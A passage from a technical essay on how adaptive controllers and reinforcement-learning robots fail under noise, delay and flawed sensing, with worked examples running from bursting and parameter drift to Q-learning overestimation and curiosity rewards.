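u = [ar + (ĉ − a)y] / b̂

If both estimates are λ times their true values, substituting this voltage into the real machine gives

ẏ = (a/λ)(r − y)

The speed still settles at r, so nothing looks wrong. But the controller now corrects errors 1/λ times as fast as the designer intended, and correcting too fast can make the joint unstable if there is any delay. With b = c = 1, a = 2 and a delay of 0.1 seconds between measuring the speed and applying the voltage, the joint becomes unstable when λ falls below about 0.12, and its speed swings up and down with growing amplitude.

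These swings provide the missing data, because a joint that keeps speeding up and slowing down shows the separate effects of motor strength and friction. The estimates move back towards their true values, the controller becomes gentle again, and the oscillation dies out. Once the speed is constant, the informative data gradually lose their weight and the estimates begin to drift again. Engineers call this cycle *bursting*. A short test during one of the quiet periods would not reveal the problem.

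Noise is not necessary for bursting. In an example from Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, a constant offset missing from the controller's model is enough. His machine obeys

y(next) = θ₀y + a + u

and the controller's model leaves out the offset a, which might be the pull of gravity on an arm. With θ₀ = 1.5, a = 0.9 and a target of 1, the estimate of θ₀ settles at 2.4. The output is exactly 1, because the error in the estimate cancels the missing offset. But each step now multiplies any deviation from the target by 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9, so the deviation changes sign every time and shrinks by only a tenth.

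Åström's linearised equations imply that this balance fails if the learning rate exceeds about 0.22, and the output then swings widely. During a large swing, the offset of 0.9 is small compared with 1.5y, so the estimate returns towards 1.5 and the swings shrink. When the output is small, the offset is relatively large again and moves the estimate back towards 2.4.

Sensor noise can also cause bursts directly. Adaptation feeds the noise into the controller's parameters, where it multiplies the machine's motion instead of just adding to it. In the simplest equation with multiplying noise that Åström analyses, large excursions are far more common than under ordinary Gaussian noise, and the output's variance is infinite if the multiplying noise is strong enough.

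### Persistent excitation

The joint bursts because its input stops being informative. *Persistent excitation* is the condition that rules this out. Write the signals as a vector φ = (u, −y), so that the machine's equation becomes ẏ = φᵀθ, with θ = (b, c). The input is persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ)φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ αI, integrated from t to t + T

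In words, every window of length T must contain at least a fixed amount of evidence about each direction in which the estimates can be wrong. If u and y are both constant at 1, an error that adds the same amount to both estimates changes the predicted ẏ by that amount times u − y, which is 0, so the data contain no evidence about this error, however long the window.

A sine wave in the voltage is enough to estimate two parameters, because the joint's response has both an amplitude and a delay. But a small wave provides little information. If b = c = 1 and the engineer adds a wave of amplitude 0.1 and frequency 1 radian per second to a constant voltage of 1, the data contain about 1,600 times less information about the size of the two estimates than about their ratio. The information grows with the square of the wave's amplitude, so doubling the amplitude gives four times as much but makes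 the motion rougher.

Robbins's forced trials could become rarer over time because the odds of his coins never changed. Persistent excitation, however, requires a fixed minimum amount of information in every time window for as long as the machine runs.

### Growing parameters under a steady output

By about 1980, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew the basic structure of the machine's equations and, usually, that no outside disturbance acted on the machine. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) objected that every real machine has fast motions missing from its model, and that small disturbances such as mains hum are always present.

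They simulated a machine that behaves mainly like ẏ + y = 2u, with an extra fast response that the controller's model ignores:

y = [2/(s + 1)] × [229/(s² + 30s + 229)] u

Here s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The controller applies u = k_y m + k_r r, where m is the measured output, and is designed to match a reference model that settles at the command. Without the extra response, the ideal parameters would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5.

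In the most revealing run, the command was constant at 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t acted on the output. The output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but the controller parameter k_y kept moving away from its starting value until the controller became unstable. This movement of a controller's parameters while the machine stays the same is called *parameter drift*.

The learning rule itself explains the movement. With both learning rates at 1, it is

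dk_r/dt = −re  and  dk_y/dt = −me

Suppose the measured output m ripples with amplitude A around a mean of 2 + ε. The error e is then ε plus the ripple. Averaged over the ripple, k_r changes at a rate of −2ε and k_y at about −2ε − A²/2. The extra term in k_y appears because m and e both contain the ripple, so their product contains its square, which does not average to zero.

The mean output stays near 2 as long as k_r + k_y is close to 0.5, so the two parameters must change at equal and opposite rates. This gives ε = −A²/8, with k_y falling and k_r rising by A²/4 per second. By a rough calculation, A is about 0.6 at the start of the run, so the parameters change by about 0.1 per second while the mean output is only 0.05 below the command. At these rates, k_y takes several minutes to reach about −17, where the controller would be unstable even if it stopped learning.

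Rohrs and colleagues also set the command to zero and applied a constant disturbance of 3.0. The output again seemed to settle, but the parameter grew until the system became unstable. In another run, they applied no disturbance and used a command that oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the machine's response exactly opposes its input. The system became unstable in that run too, but not when the command oscillated at 8 radians per second.

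They concluded that any persistent disturbance, however small, eventually makes these controllers unstable, and that engineers could not use the existing algorithms "with confidence in practical designs". They added that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, which agrees with the A²/4 above.

Because of that square, a machine with a small enough disturbance will wear out before it becomes unstable, even though "however small" is true of the equations. If a disturbance of 0.5 takes several minutes to destabilise the machine, one of eight millionths would take tens of thousands of years. The simulations in *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, 1982), the doctoral thesis behind the work, used disturbances of only a few millionths. Two colleagues thanked in the 1983 report found errors in the earlier simulations,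 and the corrected runs use 0.5 and 3.0.

Anderson describes the example as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, and treats it, like bursting, as a failure that engineers can explain and avoid. Part of the explanation is that, under a constant command, k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 give the same settled output as k_y = −10 and k_r = 10.5. The parameters can therefore move along the line through these pairs with almost nothing to oppose them, just as b̂ and ĉ could in the joint.

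If the command also varied slowly, a wrong pair of parameters would give the wrong speed of response. The rule would react to the resulting error by pushing the parameters back. They would settle where this push balances the effect of the ripple, which would leave them somewhat off. The variation has to be slow enough for the model to be accurate. In the run at 16.1 radians per second it was too fast, and the controller became unstable.

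### Remedies and their costs

Adding excitation is the only remedy that supplies the missing information. It is exploration in the sense used for bandits, and it causes extra motion and wear in the machine. A controller can instead stop adapting whenever the recent data are uninformative. This keeps the parameters from drifting, but the controller will not follow changes in the machine while adaptation is off. Some later algorithms for changing environments force occasional probes for this reason.

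A *dead zone* stops the corrections while the error is smaller than a chosen limit. In the Rohrs example the limit would have to exceed the ripple of about 0.6, so the controller would tolerate errors of up to 30 percent of the command. The designer must also know in advance how large the disturbances will be.

*Leakage*, also called σ-modification, continually pulls each parameter towards zero or some other safe value. The rule for k_y becomes

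dk_y/dt = −me − σk_y

and k_r gets a similar term. With σ = 0.05, the averaging above implies that k_y would come to rest near −5, well short of −17. The output would settle about 0.13 below the command of 2, because some error has to remain to hold the parameters against the leak. Leakage can even cause bursts of its own. If a machine needs feedback to stay stable, a long quiet period can drain away the feedback that was keeping it quiet. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so that it weakens when the machine is performing well.

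*Projection* sets hard bounds on the parameters. It works if the designer knows a range that contains good settings and no dangerous ones, but if the machine changes so much that the good settings fall outside that range, the controller cannot use them.

Engineers can also separate the time scales, by making adaptation much slower than the machine's own motion and by controlling only motions that are slow compared with those missing from the model. Slow adaptation prevents the failure of the MIT rule, because a small enough γ keeps γr² below 1 for every command the machine will receive, but it does not stop parameter drift. In the Rohrs example, a learning rate ten times lower would make the parameters drift in the same direction roughly ten times more slowly.

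Modern adaptive control has kept most of these methods. Nguyen lists leakage, e-modification, dead zones and projection as established techniques, along with newer ones such as L1 adaptive control and his own optimal control modification. Their common principle, he writes, is to limit the parameters and add damping to the adaptation. He says they largely control the known instabilities but do not eliminate them when the designer does not fully know what kind of uncertainty is involved.

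They also give up exact tracking of the reference model. In one of his simulations with very fast adaptation, a delay of 2 milliseconds made the standard controller unstable. With his modification, the same system tolerated delays of up to about 280 milliseconds, but its output settled at 1.5 for a command of 1, compared with 1.28 with leakage. With e-modification, the output settled almost exactly at 1, but with oscillations whose size and frequency changed when he doubled the command.

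NASA chose a modest form of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA, engineers added an adaptive part to a conventional controller with fixed gains. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the tracking error is excessive and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. Engineers tested the system in 2013 on an F/A-18 jet that imitated the rocket's motion, over more than 100 trajectories, including extreme cases.

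## The first learning robots and their sensing and motor errors, from 1989

An adaptive controller starts from equations for its machine and adjusts the numbers in them. *Q-learning*, which Christopher Watkins described in his doctoral thesis in 1989, needs no equations. The robot keeps a table with one number, Q(x, a), for every action a in every state x. This number estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. When the robot takes action a in state x, receives a reward r and arrives in state y, it changes one entry:

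Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount, the maximum is over all actions b available in y, and the term in square brackets is the surprise.

If the robot rates nudging the mug that leans against the wall of the bin at 0.5 and the best grasp of a free-standing mug at 0.95, then with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, a single nudge that frees the mug raises the rating for nudging to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0.855 − 0.5) = 0.5355. The rating rises although the nudge itself brings no reward, because each update to the table passes the value of a later success back one step, to the action that made it possible.

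### What the convergence proof requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. A robot breaks most of their conditions:

| Condition | On a robot |
|---|---|
| The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often | Each trial takes time and wears the hardware |
| For each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares do not, as in Robbins and Monro's method | A changing world calls for a constant rate |
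| The odds of each outcome depend only on the state and the action, and never change | Parts wear and lighting shifts |
| The learner knows which state it is in | The robot has only an observation |
| A table stores every value separately | There are usually too many states, so similar ones have to share values |
| Rewards are bounded | Designers can easily ensure this |

The proof still holds when rewards and movements are random, as long as their probabilities stay fixed, but random errors in reading the state are a problem for it.

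The proof represents each of the robot's experiences as a card listing the state, action, reward, next state and learning rate at the time. The cards form a deck with the newest on top. To take action a in state x, a player searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to its next state, using only the cards below it from then on. On tails, the search continues. The entries in the robot's table equal the best scores possible in this game. As the deck grows, the odds in the game approach the odds in the world, so the table approaches the true values.

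With learning rates of 1/n, every matching card is equally likely to come up, including those written before a finger pad wore out. With a constant rate of 0.1, the game has only a 12 percent chance of going past the 20 newest matching cards, but its odds never settle. No learning rate can correct the error when the camera misreads the state and the robot writes the wrong state on the card.

### OBELIX, a robot that pushed boxes

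In 1991 Mahadevan and Connell, at IBM, used Q-learning on OBELIX, a round robot 12 inches across that had to find cardboard boxes and push them across a cluttered laboratory. It could go forward or turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. Each of its eight sonars detected whether an object was 9 to 18 inches away and whether one was 18 to 30 inches away. An infrared sensor detected contact in front, and a high motor current indicated that the robot was stuck.

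These 18 yes-or-no readings have 262,144 combinations, so a full table for five actions has 1.3 million entries. A learning run lasted 2,000 steps, so the robot could try at most one entry in 650. The researchers therefore applied what the robot learned in one state to similar states. One method reduced the readings to nine bits and applied each update to all states that differed only slightly from the current one. The other clustered states with similar readings and values. In both methods, the robot took a random action 10 percent of the time.

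They also divided the task into three modules, each with its own rewards. The finder earned 3 when a forward move brought an object close in front of the robot and lost 1 when it didn't. The pusher earned 1 for moving forward while touching a box and lost 3 when contact broke. A third module earned 1 for freeing the robot when it was stuck and lost 3 while it stayed stuck.

With clustering, the three modules pushed a box for 72 of the 2,000 steps, compared with 35 for a single learner that handled the whole task. With the other method, the figures were 65 and 27. Mahadevan and Connell concluded that the modules were at least twice as good. But the single learner earned a reward only for pushing a box, not for approaching one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the modules from the effect of more frequent rewards. Even 72 steps is under 4 percent of the run, which the researchers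 blamed partly on sonar's poor detection of boxes.

Both learning methods found boxes better than random movement, but not as well as a hand-written program. Random movement did well only at freeing a stuck robot, because moving in random directions soon gets it loose.

OBELIX's pusher stayed in control for five steps after the robot lost contact with a box. Otherwise it would have switched off as soon as contact was lost, with no chance to correct the mistake. During those five steps, OBELIX acted on the fact that it had just been touching a box, which its current sensor readings did not show.

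### Situations that look alike

In *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, Whitehead and Ballard (1991) gave the name *perceptual aliasing* to cases where different states of the world produce the same observation, or one state produces several. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, a robot can see only forward, but whether it should back up depends on whether a battery charger is behind it.

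The harm extends beyond the two states that the robot confuses. Whitehead and Ballard describe a row of positions numbered 0 to 6. The goal, which gives a reward of 5,000, is to the right of position 6, so the robot should always move right. Its sensors cannot distinguish position 2 from position 5, so the two positions share one set of entries in the table.

With a discount of 0.9, the true value of moving right is 3,281 at position 2 and 4,500 at position 5, but the two positions share one entry. While the robot keeps moving right, one-step Q-learning updates this entry equally often from the values of positions 3 and 6, and the entry settles at about 3,540. Position 4 is one step to the left of position 5, so its value becomes 0.9 × 3,540, or 3,186.

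At position 3, a step to the right leads to position 4, so the robot estimates its value as 0.9 × 3,186 = 2,867. A step to the left leads to position 2, which looks exactly like position 5, so the robot estimates its value as 0.9 × 3,540 = 3,186. The robot therefore turns back, although the true values are 3,645 for right and 2,952 for left.

The robot then shuttles between positions 2 and 3 without any reward. Each round trip discounts the shared value, until going left from position 3 looks worse than going right. The robot now reaches the goal, but the successes from position 5 raise the shared value and the shuttling starts again. Whitehead and Ballard conclude that such a learner keeps switching between policies and never finds a stable one.

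In their own system, the robot learned where to look as well as what to do. Its sensors described only two marked objects at a time, and it could move the markers to tell similar scenes apart. But the learning method relied on a deterministic world, where an action in a given state always has the same result, which isn't true of a gripper that sometimes slips.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

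Q-learning takes the maximum over estimates that contain errors, and the maximum tends to pick an action whose error happens to be positive. If ten grasps all have a true firmness of 7, and each estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will on average be 8.54. (The expected maximum of ten standard Gaussian errors is 1.54.)

If the robot overrated every state by the same amount, it would still rank its actions correctly. It can misrank them when some states offer more options, or noisier ones, than others. Suppose the near bin has one well-tested grasp with a firmness of 8, while the far bin has those ten grasps and takes one extra step to reach. With a discount of 0.95, the robot values the far bin at 0.95 × 8.54 = 8.1 and goes there, although the bin's true value is 6.65.

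Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this error can build up when a neural network or similar method replaces the table. They assumed that each estimate is off by a random amount between −ε and ε. With n equally good actions, the maximum is then too high on average by

c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

For five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the discount is 0.95, and the robot correctly rates the final action at 1. It will then rate the previous action at 0.95 × (1 + 0.067) = 1.013, so the action further from the goal gets the higher rating. Each earlier step adds another error, and very far from the goal the rating approaches 1.27, when it should be close to 0.

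In this worst case, where every step has the full overestimate, the ratings keep the right order only if the discount is at most 1/(1 + c), here 0.9375. A low discount also causes problems on long routes, because values far from the goal become so small that a tiny error can reverse their order. For a route of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that ε must be below 0.0094 even if later values are already correct.

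One experiment compared six types of function approximator on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to reach a goal. The best type learned the task at lower discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. Two types never did better than random movement. Another often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Averaging removes the overestimate if the errors come from random rewards, the robot uses a table, and the learning rate shrinks. After 100 trials of each of the ten grasps, the overestimate falls from 1.54 to 0.15 and continues to fall. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, it stays at about 0.35. The errors of a network with a fixed number of parameters may never disappear, because the network may be unable to represent all the values accurately at once.

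van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, reduced the bias by using two sets of estimates learned from different experiences. One set picks the best action in the next state, and the other supplies its value. A grasp that was lucky in the first set is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the second, so the ten equal grasps get an average value of 7, as they should.

The double estimate can be too low. With two grasps worth 8 and 7, and the same unit errors, the worse grasp has the higher estimate in the first set 24 percent of the time. The double estimate therefore averages 7.76, while the ordinary maximum averages 8.20. The two estimates are off by similar amounts in opposite directions, and which error does more harm depends on the task.

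The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games in 2015, also overestimated some values substantially, even though the games were deterministic. A modified version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second estimator. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) notes that Double DQN, unlike the original double Q-learning method, trains only one set of estimates. The older copy probably shares many of the current network's errors, so it should be a weaker check than an independently trained network.

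### Credit for the wrong action

Q-learning can still work when a motor carries out commands imprecisely, because it estimates the average result of each command, and the robot can choose only commands. If a commanded pinch sometimes slips, that average includes the slips. A delay is more damaging because Q-learning can then credit a result to an action that did not cause it.

Imagine that a fault in the software records the result of each lift against the next grasp. The pinch still succeeds 80 percent of the time and the side grasp 60 percent. What the robot learns now depends on the order in which it tries them:

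| How the robot chooses | Estimate for pinch | Estimate for side grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of ten with the same grasp | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| At random, half of each | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Side grasp, with a random one in twenty pinches | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Strict alternation | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The robot learns nothing about the difference between the two grasps from occasional random trials, the simplest form of exploration, because it credits the result of nearly every pinch to the side grasp that follows. If it strictly alternates between them, it becomes confident that the worse grasp is better. Long runs of the same grasp largely solve the problem, but the robot then has to make ten attempts in a row with a grasp it may already expect to be worse.

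If the delay is known and constant, the designer can include the most recent commands in the state. For OBELIX, which has five actions, a delay of two steps would make the table 25 times larger. An unpredictable delay is harder, because the same recent commands can lead to different results.

An *eligibility trace* spreads each surprise over several recent actions and gives older ones less weight. In the faulty gripper that chooses at random, a trace that gives the previous action half the weight of the latest one and ignores earlier ones would produce estimates of 0.73 for the pinch and 0.67 for the side grasp. The two grasps are again in the right order, but the gap between their estimates is only a third of the true one. Kazerounian, Luciw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomous Reinforcement of Behavioral Sequences in Neural Dynamics*, used traces on a simulated robot and a real one that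 had to find a rewarded sequence of behaviours. They note that traces also help when the robot can't observe the full state.

Around 2020, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold and colleagues built a benchmark that adds adjustable noise and delay to simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and walking. The learning algorithms they tested did worse as the noise or delay grew. A simulator can vary one fault while holding the rest constant, which is seldom possible on a real robot. Engineers now often add such faults when they train robots in simulation.

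### Random slips at the edge of a cliff

Random actions can also change which policy is best. In a standard textbook example, a robot has to cross a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between the corners are a cliff. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which returns it to the start. The shortest route takes 13 steps and runs along the edge of the cliff.

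If the robot chooses one of the four directions at random 10 percent of the time, it has a 2.5 percent chance of stepping off at each of the ten squares along the edge. The chance of falling on one pass is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 0.22

Q-learning still learns the route along the edge. Its update uses the best next action, as if the robot would never again act at random. *SARSA*, a method from 1994, uses the action b that the robot actually chooses next:

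Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γQ(y, b) − Q(x, a)]

SARSA is named after the sequence in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Because the next action, b, is sometimes a step off the cliff, falls lower the values of the squares along the edge, and SARSA learns a route further away.

A route one row further up takes two more steps, but the robot falls only if it slips twice in quick succession, which happens on about 0.6 percent of passes. Falls from the edge route lose the robot about 29 points for every successful crossing. The longer route is therefore much better while the robot explores, but the edge route is better by two points once it stops exploring. The two routes score equally when a little under 1 percent of actions are random.

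Q-learning is an *off-policy* method, so it can learn about one policy while the robot follows another. SARSA is *on-policy* and evaluates the policy the robot is using, including its exploration. Singh et al. point out that a convergence proof for an on-policy method therefore has to specify more about how the learner explores. SARSA will settle on the edge route only if the random actions fade away while the robot still tries every action infinitely often, much like Robbins's forced trials.

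Slips that come from the wheels change the calculation, because the robot can't switch them off. When the command "right" sends the robot down 2.5 percent of the time, Q-learning records the fall as a result of that command, so it also learns the safer route.

But that depends on the robot recording its commands. If it instead records the movement reported by its wheel sensors, it will store the fall under "down". The values learned by Q-learning will then make moving right look safe, and the robot will take the edge, where its wheels will keep slipping. In this case, more accurate data about the movement would produce a worse policy.

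### Deciding when to trust a sensor

In the *tiger problem*, a robot faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a prize is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The robot gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, for a penalty of 1 point, and what it hears indicates the tiger's side correctly 85 percent of the time.

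If it opens a door after one report, the expected result is

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

If the robot has heard two reports that agree, the probability that they are right is 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.97, and opening the door is worth +6.7 points before subtracting the penalty for listening. That penalty is one point per report. A robot that listens until one side is ahead by two reports needs 2.7 reports on average, so it keeps about 4.0 points. Waiting for a lead of three raises the value of opening to 9.4 and the average penalty to 4.2, which leaves 5.2.

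The longer wait is better if there is only one pair of doors. If a new pair appears each time the robot opens a door, the shorter wait earns more per turn (1.08 points compared with 0.98) because the robot reaches the next prize sooner.

An ordinary Q-learner that treats the latest report as the state can't follow either plan, because it can't tell whether "tiger on the left" is the first such report or the second in a row. Its expected reward for opening a door is only −6.5, so over repeated rounds its best policy is to listen forever and lose 1 point per turn. This is perceptual aliasing again, but a robot can solve this one by remembering what it has heard.

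Problems of this kind are *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. The state determines only the probability of each observation, so the robot can keep a *belief*, a probability for every possible state, and use it to choose actions. In the tiger problem, the belief depends only on how many more times the robot has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, so a single counter is enough. In most robot tasks, the belief has to cover many positions, objects and sensor faults at once.

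The robot also needs to know how reliable its sensor is. If the true reliability is 70 percent, two agreeing reports are right only 84 percent of the time, and opening the door is worth −7.1. A systematic sensing error is just as dangerous. If an echo makes the robot hear the tiger on the wrong side every time it listens at that pair of doors, a second report adds no information and opening is still worth −6.5.

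Many later systems use a recurrent neural network instead of calculating a belief. The network carries information from one step to the next and can learn what to remember. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) tested such memory with a task in which the learner sees one of two signals at the first step and has to give the matching answer at the last. After 10,000 attempts, DQN, which had no memory, had learned nothing on tasks longer than one step. A recurrent learner did well on tasks of up to 30 steps but essentially guessed on longer ones. Its training method passed errors back through only 30 steps, so it couldn't learn that an earlier signal mattered.

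A map can hold information for longer. *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (Ramakrishnan, Jayaraman and Grauman, 2020) treats exploring a building as a POMDP and gives its simulated robots both a recurrent network and a map of free space and obstacles. Each robot places new depth images on the map using its own estimate of its position. The paper tests the robots with both perfect and noisy position readings, because an error in position puts a wall in the wrong place on the map, which can mislead the robot long after the bad reading.

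## Curiosity rewards and random signals, from 1991

Q-learning passes the value of a success back to the actions that led to it, so it has nothing to pass back until the first success. Suppose a robot has to pick the right action out of five, ten times in a row, before it gets any reward. If it acts at random, it succeeds about once in ten million attempts. At a minute per attempt, the first success takes about 19 years on average, and until then every estimate stays at zero.

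The designers of OBELIX avoided this by rewarding the robot for approaching boxes as well as for pushing them, but designers can do that only if they know the useful intermediate steps. A more general remedy is to reward the robot for finding something new:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The program calculates the *intrinsic reward* itself, usually from how new or surprising an observation is, and β sets its weight. It works as an exploration bonus, but unlike the bonus in UCB1, it is part of the reward that Q-learning passes back to earlier states. The robot can therefore learn a route to a distant place where there is something to learn.

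### Rewards for surprise and for progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, then at the Technical University of Munich, proposed such a reward in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). His system includes a *world model*, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. If the model predicts ô and the robot then observes o′, the intrinsic reward is the prediction error

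e = ‖o′ − ô‖

The robot therefore seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, its error falls and the robot moves on. Schmidhuber (2010) dates the first version to 1990.

The scheme fails if the model's prediction error can't fall. Suppose the robot can look at a sign, whose brightness always reads 1, or at a faulty lamp, whose brightness reads 0 or 1 with equal probability at each look. The model starts by predicting 0 for both, and each look moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the reading.

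The error for the sign is 1 at the first look, then 0.9, then 0.81, and about 0.005 after 50 looks. For the lamp, if the model predicts p, the error is p half the time and 1 − p the other half. The average is 0.5 for every p, so training doesn't lower it. After seven looks at the sign, its error is 0.48, so the lamp gives a larger average bonus. From then on the robot keeps returning to the lamp, because looking at it doesn't reduce that average.

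Schmidhuber described this problem in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) and proposed rewarding improvement instead. A second network learns to predict the size of the model's error. If its prediction for a situation is c, the intrinsic reward is

c before the latest observation − c after it

The robot's reward is positive when the expected error, c, falls and negative when it rises. Suppose c starts at 1 for both objects and also moves a tenth of the way towards each new error. The reward for looking at the sign grows to about 0.04 per look after ten looks, then fades, and totals 1 over all looks. The reward for looking at the lamp totals 0.5 while c falls from 1 to 0.5. After that, the lamp's positive and negative rewards cancel on average.

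Schmidhuber tested the method with Q-learning in a simulated world of 100 states, where some reactions to the learner's actions were random and others fixed. The model's error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, but he reports no average speedup.

A common shortcut omits the second network. It measures the model's error on one reading, trains the model on that reading, and measures the error on it again:

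r = e before training − e after training

This shortcut loses the protection against noise. Each look at the lamp moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest reading, so the error on that reading always shrinks by a tenth. The robot therefore receives a reward of 0.05 per look forever, although the model gets no better at predicting the next reading. The reward in this example is a tenth of the prediction error, so it ranks the sign and the lamp in the same order as the error does. With a learning rate of 1/n the false progress would fade, but a robot in a changing world needs a constant rate.

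### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

The sign is uncertain only because the model has too little data about it. More data can remove this *reducible* or *epistemic* uncertainty. The lamp's uncertainty is *irreducible* or *aleatoric* because it comes from randomness in the world or in the sensors, which remains however much data the robot collects. Only reducible uncertainty is worth exploring, which fits Piray's theorem that noise never raises the value of trying an option.

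Whether a signal is predictable depends partly on the robot. If a timer switches a lamp every three seconds, a model that receives only the current image can't predict the next change, but a model with a clock can.

A faulty camera can distort these rewards in several ways. If it shifts every image two centimetres to the left, the images remain perfectly predictable, so the bonuses fade and the robot has no incentive to investigate the error. If it adds random static to every image, the prediction error rises by about the same amount everywhere, which makes it harder to tell familiar places from new ones. A loose cable that produces static only when the arm reaches left is worse, because the robot can then produce the noise itself and, if rewarded for prediction error, will keep reaching left.

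### Later bonuses and the noisy television

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed measuring the prediction error in selected features of the image:

‖φ(o′) − φ̂(o, a)‖²

Here φ is part of a network that learns to infer which action the robot took between two successive observations. φ therefore tends to keep information about what the robot's actions affect, and it should leave out the flicker of a lamp that the robot doesn't control.

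Yuri Burda and colleagues named this the *noisy-television problem* in 2018. They put a television showing unpredictable pictures in a simulated maze, and learners rewarded for prediction error kept watching it instead of exploring. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes two versions of the problem. In one, the television is already on, and in the other, the learner holds the remote control, so its own actions cause the noise, as with the loose cable.

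Pathak's features give little protection in the second case. Hou and colleagues tested a learner using these features on a simulated car in a valley, then added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. Adding this action reduced the share of possible situations the learner visited from 91 percent to 13 percent.

*Random network distillation* (RND), which Burda and colleagues also introduced in 2018, predicts no future observation at all:

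‖f(o′) − f̂(o′)‖²

The network f has random weights that never change, and f̂ learns to copy its output. The error falls each time the robot sees the same observation, so the bonus shrinks with repeated visits, like a count-based bonus. The bonus for watching a two-state lamp soon fades because the robot has seen both states. Television static produces a new image every time, so the bonus persists.

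Another method trains several world models and rewards the robot where they disagree. For the lamp, all the models' predictions settle near 0.5, so their disagreement largely disappears even though each model still makes errors. Training and running several models takes more computing, however.

The formulas imply roughly the following for the two faults:

| Bonus | Lamp flickering between two brightnesses | Static whenever the arm reaches left |
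|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Persists | Persists |
| Prediction error in Pathak's features | Should fade | Can persist |
| RND on camera images | Fades | Persists |
| RND on joint positions | Fades | Fades |
| Disagreement among models | Mostly fades | Mostly fades, but slowly |
| Schmidhuber's change in expected error | Averages zero | Averages zero |

Joint positions protect RND from a bad camera, but they also prevent it from rewarding the robot for finding a new object.

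### A grid with one random half

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) compared several of these rewards on a simulated grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The patterns in the left half of the grid never changed, while those in the right half were random at every visit. The learner started on the random side of the boundary and took 35,000 steps. They measured success by the world model's error on the fixed half, where predicting 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07.

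Their own reward subtracts an estimate of the irreducible error:

r = e − φ(o, a)

The estimate φ (unrelated to Pathak's features) comes from a *critic*, a small network that learns how much error remains after each training step. The critic learns faster than the world model because it has to learn only how predictable a cell is, not its 200 pixels. Its estimate for the random cells first came within 5 percent of the correct value by step 400. The critic has about 3 percent as many parameters as the world model.

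In the lamp example, the critic would settle at 0.45, not 0.5, because it measures the error on a reading that the model has just trained on. The lamp would still give a reward of 0.05 per look, the same as with the shortcut. But if the critic has learned from similar signs that their error eventually vanishes, the first look at a new sign gives a reward of 1, compared with 0.1 under the shortcut. The reward includes all the error that training can still remove, so learnable things stand out much more clearly from the noise.

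| Intrinsic reward | Final error on fixed half | Time in fixed half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | 0% |
| RND on the pixel patterns | 6.84 | 1% |
| Count of visits to each cell | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step improvement (the shortcut) | 2.94 | 32% |
| None, moving at random | 2.35 | 43% |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 | 53% |
| Critic with a separate entry for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
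| Critic as a neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| Critic given the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

Random movement did better than four of the intrinsic rewards. Bhaskara and Wang point out that the grid has no obstacles and the learner starts beside the fixed half, so a random walk reaches it easily. A random walk would do much worse in a maze. The neural critic's final error is 21 percent below that of random movement, a useful gain but small compared with the harm from a badly chosen bonus.

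The time spent in the fixed half doesn't explain all the results. The shortcut and the table-based critic spent the same share of time there late in training, but their errors were 2.94 and 1.91. Bhaskara and Wang attribute visit counting's poor result to the time it spent among the random cells, but visit counting spent more time in the fixed half than random movement did. The order of visits may matter, because the model trained only on the current cell and could lose what it had learned about earlier cells.

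The neural critic took 13,400 steps to bring the error below 3. At a minute per step, that would take a robot more than nine days. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only on this grid, and they propose trying it next on simulated robots and video games.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

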